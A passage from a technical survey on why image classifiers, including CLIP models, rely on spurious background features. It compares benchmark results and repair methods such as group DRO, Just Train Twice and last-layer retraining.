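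In the largest test of scale so far, *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on many common Western-centred benchmarks levelled off at 100 billion examples, while accuracy on tests of cultural diversity still improved substantially. We would expect this if models have little left to gain on common concepts but still have too few examples of rare ones. The researchers also warn that filtering for quality, often with CLIP itself, can remove some of the rare material.

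### Rare combinations of common things

These counts mostly concern classes, whereas a rare attribute is usually a rare combination. Ducks are common and so are forests, but few photographs show a duck in a forest. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence* measures this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), calculated from the words in pretraining captions:

PMI(a, y) = log [ p(a, y) / (p(a) × p(y)) ]

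Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of p(a | y) / p(a), the attribute term of the Bayes formula with the core features left out. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tested CLIP on synthetic images of an ImageNet class together with something else. Accuracy correlated with PMI at 0.99, and it differed by 18% between the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI and the 5% with the lowest.

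A correlation that high must come from averages over many images, because CLIP is either right or wrong about any single one. The synthetic images may also have shown the unusual pairs less clearly. Still, the correlation's direction and regularity match the formula's prediction, even though CLIP's makers never chose a spurious attribute.

A model can handle a combination of objects that never appeared in its pretraining data. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) selected photographs whose objects never occurred together in the pretraining data, and tested how well CLIP models matched them with captions. Performance depended on how often each object had appeared without the others. Extra pictures of ducks in ordinary places may therefore help a model recognize a duck in a forest, even if none of them shows a forest.

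### Tests with unusual backgrounds

Waterbirds offers a simple check because zero-shot CLIP never trains on its skewed photographs. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP on all four groups. The last column repeats the accuracies for standard training from the first section.

| Group | Zero-shot CLIP | Trained on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
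| Waterbird on water | 88.3% | 96.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 70.1% | 72.6% |
| Landbird on land | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 90.5% | 73.3% |

CLIP's accuracy falls by 18.2 points when waterbirds appear on land instead of water, and by 8.6 points when landbirds appear on water instead of land. For the network trained on the skewed Waterbirds data, the drops are 23.7 and 26.0 points. CLIP could not have learned the link between bird type and background from Waterbirds, so it presumably learned it from how people photograph and caption birds. Although its drops are smaller, CLIP does no better on its worst group than the trained network.

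Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal, a test set of natural photographs, in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They downloaded pictures of animals from the nature site iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they kept the backgrounds where one particular CLIP model was most and least accurate, if the accuracies differed by more than 5%. The dataset contains about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal. That CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

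The table shows some of the tested models. ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches, and B, L and bigG are model sizes in increasing order. The last column is the error rate on the harder backgrounds divided by the error rate on the easier ones, calculated from the accuracies.

| Model | Training data | Easier background | Harder background | Drop | Error ratio |
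|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the photographs) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 1.8 |
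| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 1.7 |

Larger CLIP models had smaller drops, and so did models trained on carefully filtered collections such as DataComp-1B. A bigger collection did not reliably help by itself. The researchers conclude that larger models are more robust, and they report that this holds after correcting for overall accuracy. However, the error ratio is similar at every size. Each CLIP model in the table makes nearly twice as many errors on the harder backgrounds, so the larger models seem to have improved overall without becoming much more even across backgrounds.

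They also tested two early assistants that combine CLIP-type vision with a language model, giving them 20 possible answers per picture. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 40.1% to 30.1%, a loss of about a quarter of its correct answers, and MiniGPT4's fell from 48.0% to 39.7%. Both models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current assistants, so these results show that the problem can pass from CLIP to an assistant, but they don't measure how large it is today.

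### Background or pose?

CounterAnimal's easier and harder photographs differ in more than their backgrounds. Flamingos against the sky are usually flying, while those in water are usually standing. The animals may also be smaller or partly hidden in one group. The selection used a model's accuracy, so nobody checked that the harder background was rarer in the pretraining data.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu et al., 2025) used image-segmentation models to separate objects from their backgrounds before classifying them. This improved accuracy on every background test in the paper, including CounterAnimal, which suggests the background causes some of the errors. However, one version also crops the picture to the object and enlarges it, which could account for part of the improvement.

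Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, measured how many of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal come from the background. They grouped each picture's patches into regions, hid one region at a time, and measured how far the similarity to the predicted class fell. They called an error background-driven if the regions that mattered most lay outside the animal. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easier photographs and 46.6% of the harder ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors, respectively, were background-driven. By these figures, the background accounts for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate between the two groups. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

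This count probably understates the effect. A network can rely mainly on the bear and still use the grass to decide between polar bear and brown bear, as the Bayes formula implies it should when the core features are unclear. The method would count a resulting error as a confusion between similar animals.

Agarwal and colleagues then built a test that keeps the object the same and changes the background. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. The accuracy of a mid-sized CLIP model (ViT-B/16) fell by 23.8 points on average, with drops ranging from almost nothing in a few classes to more than 50 points in others. People who compared the edited objects with the originals rated how well they were preserved at 4.86 out of 5, according to the 2026 supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*.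 The test is the best evidence here that the background itself matters, though a swan in a kitchen is a harsher test than a swan on grass, and some of the drop may come from the editing.

A repeat of the test covered 18 CLIP-type models, including Google's SigLIP2, the newest of them. The table also shows the results with the object made smaller.

| Model | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven errors | Accuracy, smaller object | Background-driven errors |
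|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 52.2% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| CLIP ViT-H, high resolution (DFN-5B) | 65.2% | 15.9% | 39.3% | 30.4% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-B/16, high resolution | 64.9% | 20.3% | 36.4% | 39.3% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-SO | 63.3% | 25.3% | 36.9% | 42.3% |

Newer models make fewer errors, but the background causes at least as large a share of them as in older models. Shrinking the object roughly doubles that share in most models, because a smaller object provides less evidence of its class and the background then has more influence on the prediction.

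The benefit of filtered data is less clear here than in CounterAnimal. With 32-pixel patches, the model trained on DataComp-1B had a background-driven share of 23.6%, compared with 14.0% for OpenAI's. With 16-pixel patches, the shares were almost equal (14.2% and 15.6%).

### Are CLIP models more robust than ImageNet models?

CLIP is known for its robustness on altered versions of ImageNet, and *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) supports that reputation. It compared 89 models on images sorted by how strongly they showed the spurious features of their class. Zero-shot CLIP did better on images with weak spurious features than its accuracy on the other images would predict. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP better than linear classifiers at rejecting pictures that contain only a misleading cue. However, CLIP was much worse than they were with ambiguous names ("crane" the bird or the machine) and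 with text printed in the image.

On CounterAnimal, the order is reversed. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and the ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet have almost the same accuracy on the easier backgrounds, but the ImageNet model is 4.7 points ahead on the harder ones. ConvNeXt-L similarly leads the DataComp model by 1.6 points on the harder backgrounds.

The choice of photographs can explain much of this disagreement. If two models are equally good but have different weaknesses, a test built from the pictures on which one does worst will make the other look more robust. Many of the altered ImageNet sets target the weaknesses of ImageNet models, while CounterAnimal deliberately targets those of CLIP. Wang, Lin and colleagues point out that some of the older test sets also overlap with CLIP's pretraining data, which would raise CLIP's scores. ImageNet models have an advantage on CounterAnimal because they trained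 on labelled examples of those same animals. Each family has learned the correlations in its own data, and neither kind of test settles which family uses shortcuts more.

Learning from captions may not protect a network from relying on spurious features. Wang, Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified linear version of CLIP with one core feature and one spurious feature, such as the background, which almost always agree in training. If the core feature has strength 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, and the background has strength 2 and noise of standard deviation 0.5, their formulas give an accuracy of at least 98% when the two features agree and at most about 34% when they disagree. As in the earlier theory, the network relies on the background because it is stronger and less noisy.

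They also fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of nine kinds of object, each shown against its own background colour 80% of the time. CLIP's training method gave no real advantage over ordinary training with labels, even when the captions named the background colour, which might have helped the network separate it from the object.

### Pretraining data and worst-group accuracy

Developers often adapt a pretrained network to their own small labelled dataset, and the skew of that dataset then matters too. Yang and colleagues compared starting weights in their benchmark, including weights pretrained on ImageNet-1K (1.2 million labelled images), ImageNet-21K (14 million) and SWAG (3.6 billion Instagram pictures labelled by their hashtags). The table gives worst-group accuracy after standard training without group labels.

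| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds | NICO++ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet-1K | 49.4% | 33.3% | 40.4% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21K | 69.9% | 50.0% | 47.5% |
| ViT-B, SWAG | 82.7% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-B, CLIP on LAION-2B | 45.2% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| ViT-B, CLIP on OpenAI's data | 26.5% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | 67.0% | 40.0% | 59.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-21K | 74.5% | 40.0% | 45.3% |

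The vision transformer's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 33 points higher with SWAG pretraining than with ImageNet-1K pretraining, although the training set had the same 56 waterbirds on land. The researchers conclude that larger and more varied pretraining data help the worst group. A network that already has good features for birds needs fewer examples to connect them with the label, which would explain the gain.

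But size can't be the whole reason. LAION-2B has over two billion images, yet the CLIP network trained on it did worse on Waterbirds than the network trained on ImageNet-1K. Pretraining the ResNet-50 on the larger ImageNet raised its score by 7.5 points on Waterbirds, made no difference on NICO++ and lowered its score by 14 points on the chest X-rays in CheXpert. Yang and colleagues tested SWAG with only one type of network, and SWAG differs from the other collections in its labels as well as its size.

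OpenAI's CLIP scored 70.1% on its worst Waterbirds group without any training on the dataset, but a network that started from OpenAI's CLIP weights scored 26.5% after training on it. The two experiments may have used different versions of CLIP, and CLIP weights may need gentler training settings than this comparison used. Even so, we would expect a drop when a network trains on a set in which 95% of the backgrounds match the label.

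Two other studies found milder losses of the same kind. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, CLIP lost much of its advantage after its image network received a new last layer trained on ImageNet. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tested networks on pictures that showed a misleading cue without the object. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K were fooled less often than those trained only on ImageNet-1K, but fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K undid part of the improvement.

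## What rebalancing and retraining reveal about the cause

Researchers have proposed many ways to raise worst-group accuracy. Most change only one part of ordinary training, so their results are also evidence about what caused the errors. For example, if a network recognises blond men after only its last layer is retrained, the earlier layers must already have extracted enough information about hair.

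### The main repairs

Reweighting divides each image's loss by its group's share of the data, so all groups count equally. Subsampling discards images at random until every group is the size of the smallest. Either way, the attribute stops predicting the label, and the starting odds from the Bayes formula become 1 to 1. If skewed odds were the only problem, the two methods should work about equally well.

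Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ)), summing over the n_g images i in group g

In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and updates the network on all groups at every step. Researchers combine it with early stopping or a strong penalty on large network weights, because a network that has memorized every training image has almost no loss left to reduce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) also describes adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of training images in the group. This gives extra priority to small groups, since the network usually does worse on new images from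 them. In Waterbirds, the added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no group labels on the training images:

1. Train a standard network, stop early, and list the training images it misclassifies.
2. Train a new network on all the images, counting each listed image several times.

If the second network counts each listed image 50 times, the odds against "waterbird" on a land background would fall from 62:1 to about 1.5:1, given the early errors that Liu and colleagues found in Waterbirds. JTT should work if early errors mostly come from groups for which the shortcut gives the wrong label.

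Deep feature reweighting (DFR) changes the least. It freezes all but the last layer of a network that has finished standard training, then retrains that layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. The frozen layers turn each image into a list of features, and the last layer weights them. DFR can succeed only if the frozen layers already represent the core features.

The table compares these methods. Most of the results come from Liu and colleagues. The DFR row uses results that Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, collected from earlier papers. CVaR DRO minimizes the loss on the fraction of images with the highest current losses, and Learning from Failure is the method with a deliberately biased helper network.

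| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| CVaR DRO | 96.0% | 75.9% | 82.5% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 91.2% | 78.0% | 85.1% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DFR | 93.3% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |

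These results are strong evidence against inherent difficulty as the main cause in these two datasets. Group DRO used the same 56 training images of waterbirds on land as standard training, but it raised accuracy on this group from 72.6% to at least 91.4%. If the pictures were too unclear to classify, changing the objective could not have helped this much.

Accuracy rose from about 73% to over 91% on both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so a general shift towards predicting "waterbird" can't explain the gain either. Such a shift would help the first group but hurt the second. In CelebA, a shift towards predicting "blond" could explain some of the gain, because both groups of blond people started with lower accuracy than the non-blond groups.

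Comparing JTT with CVaR DRO supports the learning-order explanation. Both emphasise images with high losses, but JTT fixes its list after early training, while CVaR DRO keeps revising its own. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by updating JTT's list during the second stage. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% with updates every 50 passes through the data, but 77.1% with updates every 10. Early errors seem to identify the images misclassified because of the shortcut better than later errors, which come from a network already trained to correct the early ones.

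### Why discarding images can beat upweighting them

In large networks, subsampling reduces worst-group error much more than reweighting does. Large CelebA models trained with reweighting had a worst-group error of over 60%. Sagawa and colleagues then subsampled every group to 1,387 images, the number of blond men, which left 3.4% of the training set. A large model trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best small model trained with reweighting on the full dataset had a worst-group error of 25.6%, although the two models had almost the same average error (11.1% and 11.3%).

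The earlier memorization calculation explains the difference. For 1,000 training images with 50 in the minority, using the shortcut requires 200 units of memorization and using the core feature requires 460. Reweighting changes neither figure.

Subsampling leaves 50 majority and 50 minority images. Using the shortcut still requires 200 units of weight, because all 50 exceptions remain, but using the core feature now requires only 46. The model with the smallest weights therefore now uses the core feature instead of the shortcut.

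The number of blond men stayed at 1,387 while the error on the worst group fell by about three quarters, so a shortage of blond men in absolute terms can't have caused most of the original error. The number of other people in the dataset mattered more. Having less data doesn't help in itself, since a random tenth of Waterbirds gave much worse results than a group-balanced tenth in Fazla and Hashemi's comparison.

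Subsampling discarded about 157,000 CelebA images that could have helped the network learn about hair. When the minority group is very small, subsampling may leave too few images to train on.

### How much of the fault lies in the last layer

DFR's results suggest that networks trained the standard way often learn the core features but give them too little weight. On CelebA, retraining one layer raised worst-group accuracy to 88.3%, about the same as group DRO, which trained the whole network.

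Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the original, skewed data, then retrained its last layer on artificial images balanced across clusters. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.2% to 88.6% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 82.6% on CelebA, with the best of the three artificial set sizes tried. The frozen layers had never been trained on a balanced dataset of birds or faces, but they contained enough information to classify most of the minority correctly.

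However, these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, so they may have learned the core features there rather than from Waterbirds. DFR's success shows that the features were present after training on Waterbirds, but not that a network would learn them from skewed data alone.

The result also depends on how researchers retrain the layer. Luo and colleagues retrained it once on 728 real CelebA images with equal groups and reached only 62.8%, more than 25 points below the published DFR result. They attribute part of the gap to the choice of images, because a single random subset of the larger groups can be unrepresentative. The standard procedure repeats the subsampling several times and adds a penalty that pushes many of the layer's weights to zero. So a poor result from one retraining is weak evidence that the core features are missing.

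### The 12-dataset benchmark

Yang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, training more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They tried 16 random settings for each method on each dataset, then reran the best one with three random seeds. For their main results, they trained models and chose settings without group labels, so methods that normally balance groups balanced classes instead.

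The table shows selected worst-group accuracies. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs. cRT, one of the long-tail methods that did not help on ImageNet-GLT, retrains the last layer with balanced classes.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | MultiNLI | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 82.1% | 41.7% | 68.6% | 66.4% | 59.9% |
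| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% | 82.6% | 60.4% | 64.9% | 65.1% | 60.1% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 68.3% | 83.1% | 74.7% | 67.4% | 64.1% | 64.5% |
| cRT | 76.3% | 69.6% | 83.1% | 74.6% | 68.1% | 65.4% | 66.1% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 81.4% | 75.8% | 67.1% | 63.8% | 66.2% |

(The benchmark results for FairDropout given earlier have the same two figures for standard training on Waterbirds and CelebA, but the other way round. One of the published tables has probably switched them.)

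Without group labels, JTT and group DRO lose most of their advantage on Waterbirds. DFR keeps much of its advantage, probably because it normally retrains on validation images. In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so balancing the classes there also balances the groups.

Yang and colleagues then split the network into its feature layers and its final classifier, and balanced the data for one while training the other as usual. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, compared with standard training of both parts.

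| Balanced data used for | Spurious correlation | Class imbalance | Attribute imbalance | Attributes absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature layers | −0.3 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| Final classifier | +8.1 | +11.9 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

They conclude that standard training learns good enough features under spurious correlation and class imbalance, but not under attribute imbalance. On this reading, a network trained on Waterbirds has learned features that identify a duck but relies more on the background. A network trained on few images of animals in the dark may never have learned the features it needs to recognize a cat in the dark, in which case reweighting its existing features cannot help.

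The first half of that conclusion is well supported, though mostly by DFR with group labels rather than by the 8.1-point gain. The benchmark balances classes rather than groups by default. If the experiment did the same, much of that gain could come from correcting for a rare label. In the main results, cRT gained 7.2 points on Waterbirds and 12.0 on CelebA, which each have a rare label. It gained only 1.0 on MetaShift, which Yang and colleagues mark as having a spurious correlation and no other skew.

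The evidence for the second half is much weaker. A gain of 1.1 points is small compared with the variation between runs, which was 2.3 points for standard training on MultiNLI. Only two of the 12 datasets, MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, have attribute imbalance alone, and MultiNLI contains text rather than images. The figure of 0.0 may also be weak evidence about rare attributes, because balancing the classes would barely have changed the data if they were already fairly even.

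*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* gives stronger support to the idea that rare attributes affect the features. In its experiments, a group's share of the data mattered much more when researchers retrained whole networks than when they retrained only the last layer. Together, the two studies make it plausible that networks learn poor features for some rare attributes, but neither shows that this is generally true.

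### Repairs with eight minority images

Most tests of these methods use datasets with hundreds of minority images, or a validation set with many of them. Delzer and Bender tested a harder case that they consider realistic for medicine. They trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights on 800 images and kept 200 for validation. In every version shown below except follicles, the misleading attribute matched the label in 98% of images, so each of the two minority groups had eight training images and two validation images.

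One study compared DFR and group DRO with several methods that use explanations of the network's decisions. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which edits a picture until the network's prediction changes. If a teacher judges that the true class is still the same, the edit must have changed something irrelevant, such as a watermark. CFKD then adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label.

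The table gives the average of the four groups' accuracies. The follicle dataset contains microscope images in which the size of an ovarian follicle is a misleading cue to its stage of development.

| Task (misleading attribute) | Images per group for DFR | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair (sex) | 8 | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 8 | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
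| Cancer in tissue (hospital) | 8 | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| Follicle stage (size) | 93 | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

DFR hardly helped with blond hair, but the network may still have had features for hair. Delzer and Bender had so few images that they reused training images for DFR. The network had memorized these images, including the minority ones, and classified nearly all of them correctly. The loss was therefore close to zero, and retraining barely changed the last layer. On the follicle images, which the network had not fully memorized, DFR gained 10 points.

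CFKD's lead is partly due to extra information, because the teacher in these experiments was a second network trained on a version of the dataset with equal groups, standing in for a human expert. CFKD still shows that new minority images can help where reusing the same eight images does not, provided someone can label the new ones reliably.

### Groups that miss the cause

Balancing can also fail because it uses the wrong groups. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* with four datasets, including chest X-rays. In the X-rays, the label was fluid around the lungs and the misleading attribute was a pacemaker. The presence or absence of a pacemaker matched the label in 95% of the X-rays of one sex and 80% of those of the other. A network that relied on pacemakers would perform differently for men and women, although sex was not the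 cause.

Balancing by sex, the obvious response to a gap between the sexes, lowered performance in 10 of 16 experiments across the four datasets. The table shows results averaged over group DRO and balanced sampling. Here and in the table, "sex" stands for the equivalent attribute in each dataset.

| Groups used for balancing | Accuracy for the worse sex | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
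| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Sex and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Misleading attribute and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| All three | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Balancing the data by pacemaker and label narrowed the gap between men and women more than balancing by sex did. The chest-drain explanation for differences between the sexes in X-ray classifiers follows the same logic, but here the researchers had built the cause into the data, so they could check the answer.

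Alloula and colleagues found that performance depended on how closely the training data, reweighted by the chosen groups, could match the balanced test data. Giving men and women equal weight, for example, leaves the link between pacemakers and fluid intact. So a failed attempt at balancing doesn't rule out a skewed dataset as the cause, since the researchers may have balanced an attribute that only accompanies the real problem. Reweighting by random groups also usually did harm. Errors in the labels for the right groups were less serious. Group DRO and balanced sampling still beat standard training when over 10% of the group labels were wrong.

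Finding the right groups automatically is difficult when the minority is tiny. Delzer and Bender clustered heatmaps of the regions that influenced each prediction, which worked almost perfectly for simple pictures of squares on bright or dark backgrounds. But on the hair-colour task, the clusters often reflected background colour instead of the person's sex, and the researchers could not obtain usable group labels.

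### Generated images and edited features

If a shortage of varied minority images causes the errors, adding new ones should help more than repeating old ones. Luo and colleagues tried adding new images without using group labels. They clustered each class by its CLIP features, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce images of each cluster. They generated more images for the smaller clusters until the training set had doubled. They also generated a balanced set for retraining the last layer.

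In the MetaShift task, a classifier trains on images of cats on beds and sofas and dogs with benches and bikes, then has to recognise cats and dogs on shelves. The table lists the two parts of the method separately.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| With generated images of each class | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| With generated images of small clusters | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
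| Standard, then last layer retrained on generated images | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Both parts together | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Extra pictures of small clusters raised worst-group accuracy by 4 to 6 points, while ordinary generated pictures had almost no effect or lowered it slightly. The choice of pictures therefore mattered more than their number. Retraining the last layer had a much larger effect on Waterbirds and CelebA, where also adding new training images gained only another 0.9 and 3.1 points.

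On MetaShift, new training images added 5.7 points even after retraining. This fits the idea that better features matter more when the test involves an attribute that the training set lacks. But MetaShift is one small dataset, with 1,024 training images, and results on it varied by nearly two points between runs. The generator and CLIP were also trained on huge web collections, so the method adds outside knowledge about animals and backgrounds rather than extracting more from the original images.

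In *HSFM*, Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026) edit features directly instead of generating images. They freeze a trained network and store its features for an equal number of training images from each class. They then find the validation images with the highest losses and adjust the stored features so that a last layer trained on the adjusted features does better on those images. The process takes a few minutes on a single graphics processor and needs no group labels.

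Like DFR, the method assumes that the frozen features already contain the information needed to classify the images correctly. Yazdan Parast and colleagues report that it also helps distinguish similar car models or flower species, where nobody has identified a shortcut. An improvement from this kind of retraining therefore shows that the last layer could use its features better, but not that a spurious attribute caused the errors. Some of the highest-loss images may also be mislabeled, which would steer the edits in the wrong direction.

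### Choosing a model without seeing the minority

Even methods that train without group labels usually need them to choose settings. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both are lower than with standard training. Tuning by average accuracy selected longer training and weaker penalties, which allow more memorization.

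JTT doesn't need many labelled validation images. It still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 images, a tenth of the validation set, but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. This validation set has an even mix of backgrounds, so a random sample of the same size from ordinary data would contain far fewer minority images.

Yang and colleagues found a partial substitute for group labels when they compared rules for deciding when to stop training on six datasets. Stopping when worst-class accuracy peaked gave a worst-group accuracy that was, on average, 1.8 points lower than stopping at the best possible moment. Stopping when overall accuracy peaked gave one 15.0 points lower. The gap for the worst-class rule was larger on CelebA (5.0 points), and the rule should fail when the classes have equal accuracy but a group within one of them does badly.

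With very few validation images, even correct group labels don't help much. Delzer and Bender had two validation images per minority group, so measured accuracy for each group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would score 100% about half the time and 0% about one time in eleven. Some of their repairs worked better with imperfect group labels than with correct ones, which they attribute to the noise in these accuracy measurements.

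Researchers may also be choosing models at the wrong stage. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProME* that a network with low worst-group accuracy can have good features and a bad last layer. Choosing a version of the network before retraining the last layer could therefore discard the one with the best features. They instead save several versions during training, retrain the last layer of each on balanced validation data, and then pick the best.

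The method also splits the training images in half by a measure of confidence and encourages the network to perform equally well on both halves. The low-confidence half only roughly approximates the minority, since minority images could make up at most 10% of it in Waterbirds. The full method reached an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method that used the same group labels. The earlier results came from other papers with their own procedures, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

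### The cost in precision

Higher worst-group accuracy often comes with lower precision, and Yang and colleagues warn that this could be serious in medical diagnosis.

The CelebA results of Liu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much precision group DRO and JTT lose compared with standard training. When the groups are weighted by their training shares, about 84% of the people whom the standard network labels blond are blond. The published accuracies imply that this share falls to 68–71% for group DRO and 55–57% for JTT. JTT would label 21–27% of all faces blond, although only 15% are.

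Part of JTT's gain on blond men must therefore come from predicting "blond" more often rather than from recognising blond hair better. Worst-group accuracy alone can't separate the two. A fairer test of whether a repair has improved the features would adjust each method's cut-off so that they all predict "blond" equally often, and then compare them.
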